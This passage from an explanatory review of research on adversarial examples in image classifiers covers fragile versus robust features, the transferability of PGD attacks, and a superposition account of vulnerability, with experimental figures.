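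In a second experiment, they tried to remove the fragile features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded almost as it did to the training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on these pictures had some resistance to attack. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, the resistance almost disappeared. Fragility therefore depends on the training data as well as on the architecture and training method.

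### Objections and adversarial examples that do not transfer

One objection is that the perturbations may also slightly strengthen robust features of the target class. Gabriel Goh found that this could account for a small part of the accuracy with random targets. This effect cannot explain the result with fixed wrong targets, where the robust features point to the wrong class.

Nakkiran raises a stronger objection by training a network on adversarial examples that don't transfer to other networks. The trained network learns almost nothing about ordinary images, so some adversarial examples do not depend on predictive features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this. They claim only that fragile features are one sufficient cause of vulnerability, and they think Nakkiran's result supports their account of why adversarial examples transfer.

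Crawford and colleagues measured how common such examples are in ordinary PGD attacks. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then gave the original and perturbed images to four copies trained from different random weights. They scored each adversarial example by how much the perturbation changed the copies' average output. A score of 1 means the average output changes as much as it does between natural images of the two classes, and a score near 0 means the perturbation hardly changes it. At ε = 1/255, 64.3% of successful adversarial examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

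These figures may exaggerate how many small perturbations are specific to one network. The measure uses probabilities, which hardly change while the margin is large. A perturbation that pushed all five networks in the same harmful direction would still get a low score if it carried only the attacked one over its boundary.

Other results suggest a real difference between ordinary PGD examples and examples designed not to transfer. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured adversarial images, as they had done with the training images. Ordinary PGD examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples designed not to transfer kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. In the examples they plotted, the loss formed a sharp dip around non-transferring examples, but around ordinary PGD examples it was about as smooth as around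 natural images.

Sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly, also affected the two kinds differently. At ε = 1/255, it reduced the share of examples scoring below 0.1 from 64.3% to 27.8% and raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1%. But perturbations that changed the features shared between networks had an average Euclidean length of 0.38 with or without this training, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

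Of the examples in these experiments, those that do not transfer most resemble the irregular pockets that Szegedy and colleagues proposed in 2013. Where they are the nearest adversarial examples, they support an alternative to the linear explanation, because a sharply curved response helps create them. They do not account for attacks at the usual 8/255, because almost all of those attacks also affected the other networks.

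A third objection is that training on the cleaned-up images gives little protection against larger perturbations. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, a network trained on these images in the ordinary way had an accuracy of 42.2% under attack at ε = 3/255, compared with 3.7% for one trained the same way on the original images. At 8/255, the first network's accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for the adversarially trained network. According to Crawford and colleagues, Ang Li and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a gap shows robust features are not enough to make a network robust.

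Crawford and colleagues conclude instead that a robust feature can itself be made up of many fragile ones, which ordinary training picks up again. At 8/255, more than 90% of the successful attacks on the network trained on the cleaned-up images also noticeably changed the outputs of its copies, so the attacks seem to use learned features rather than one network's irregularities. If robust features can be made up of fragile ones, editing the images alone can't remove the fragile features, because the way a network is trained also affects which features it extracts.

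### Features that share dimensions

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026, experiments first released in October 2025), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues look for the cause of the sensitivity in how networks store features. A layer with m units can store at most m features in perpendicular directions. Networks often store more by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. A change in one feature then also affects the values the network computes for the features that overlap with it.

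For example, suppose a network stores the evidence for three classes in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, −0.71), and computes each class's logit by projecting the stored point onto that class's direction. The correct class is the one with the most evidence. For evidence of 0.4, 0.5 and 0, the stored point is (0.4, 0.5), and the network correctly predicts class 2. Adding 0.1 to the evidence for class 3 moves the point to about (0.47, 0.43), and the network predicts class 1. Class 2 still has the most evidence, so this is an adversarial example, and every step that creates it is linear.

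Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a task of this kind. A matrix W compresses the evidence for k classes into m dimensions, and the logit of class c is the product of a weight vector w_c with the compressed result. The perturbation of fixed Euclidean length that most raises the logit of class t relative to that of class s is proportional to

Wᵀ(w_t − w_s).

The cosine similarity between this formula and the perturbations that PGD found was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30. Random directions had a similarity of about zero. With biases and a ReLU added to the outputs, the similarities for the two larger networks were again 0.96 and 0.92.

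The close match is unsurprising, because the formula is the gradient of the margin between the two classes, and that gradient is the same everywhere in a linear network. The ReLU version is not a demanding test either, because the compression is still linear and the ReLU comes after the last layer, where it leaves positive logits unchanged. The formula's contribution is to explain the gradient in terms of how the class directions overlap.

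Varying the overlap gives better evidence about the cause. When each class had its own dimension, 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples at any size tested. With two dimensions, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

Stevinson and colleagues also varied how often the evidence for different classes occurred together, using seven classes in two dimensions. When the classes were independent, networks trained from different random weights arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the data linked classes in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations fixed the order of all seven classes, 98% transferred. These networks were all linear, so the 5% transfer rate shows that linearity alone does not make attacks transfer. The networks also have to learn similar weights, which Goodfellow and colleagues had assumed they would.

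For larger models, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, a type of image classifier that processes a picture as a set of patches, with a narrow layer just before the logits. From the final weights, they predicted how an attack from one class to another should affect the remaining classes. They then compared this with the first-order effect of actual PGD perturbations on those classes' logits. The results for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 were:

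| Width of the narrow layer | Correlation between predicted and actual effects | Accuracy, unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell in two other architectures as the layer widened from two to ten dimensions, from 0.80 to 0.33 in a ResNet-50 and from 0.70 to 0.15 in an MLP-Mixer. In vision transformers without a narrow layer, a stronger penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions that held most of the variation from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

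Overlap in the last layer therefore affects which other classes an attack disturbs, but it does not seem to be the main reason these vision transformers are easy to fool, because accuracy under attack was almost equally low at every width. Stevinson and colleagues took this as evidence that reduced capacity does not cause the vulnerability, but it also shows that widening the last layer to reduce overlap between classes hardly protects the network.

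Stevinson and colleagues say their account refines the linear explanation, and they claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples, not that it is necessary. In the small networks, superposition provides the cause missing from the linear explanation, because the overlap between features determines which directions are steep. In image classifiers, the overlap that matters may be in earlier layers, where the features have no known labels, so researchers first have to identify them.
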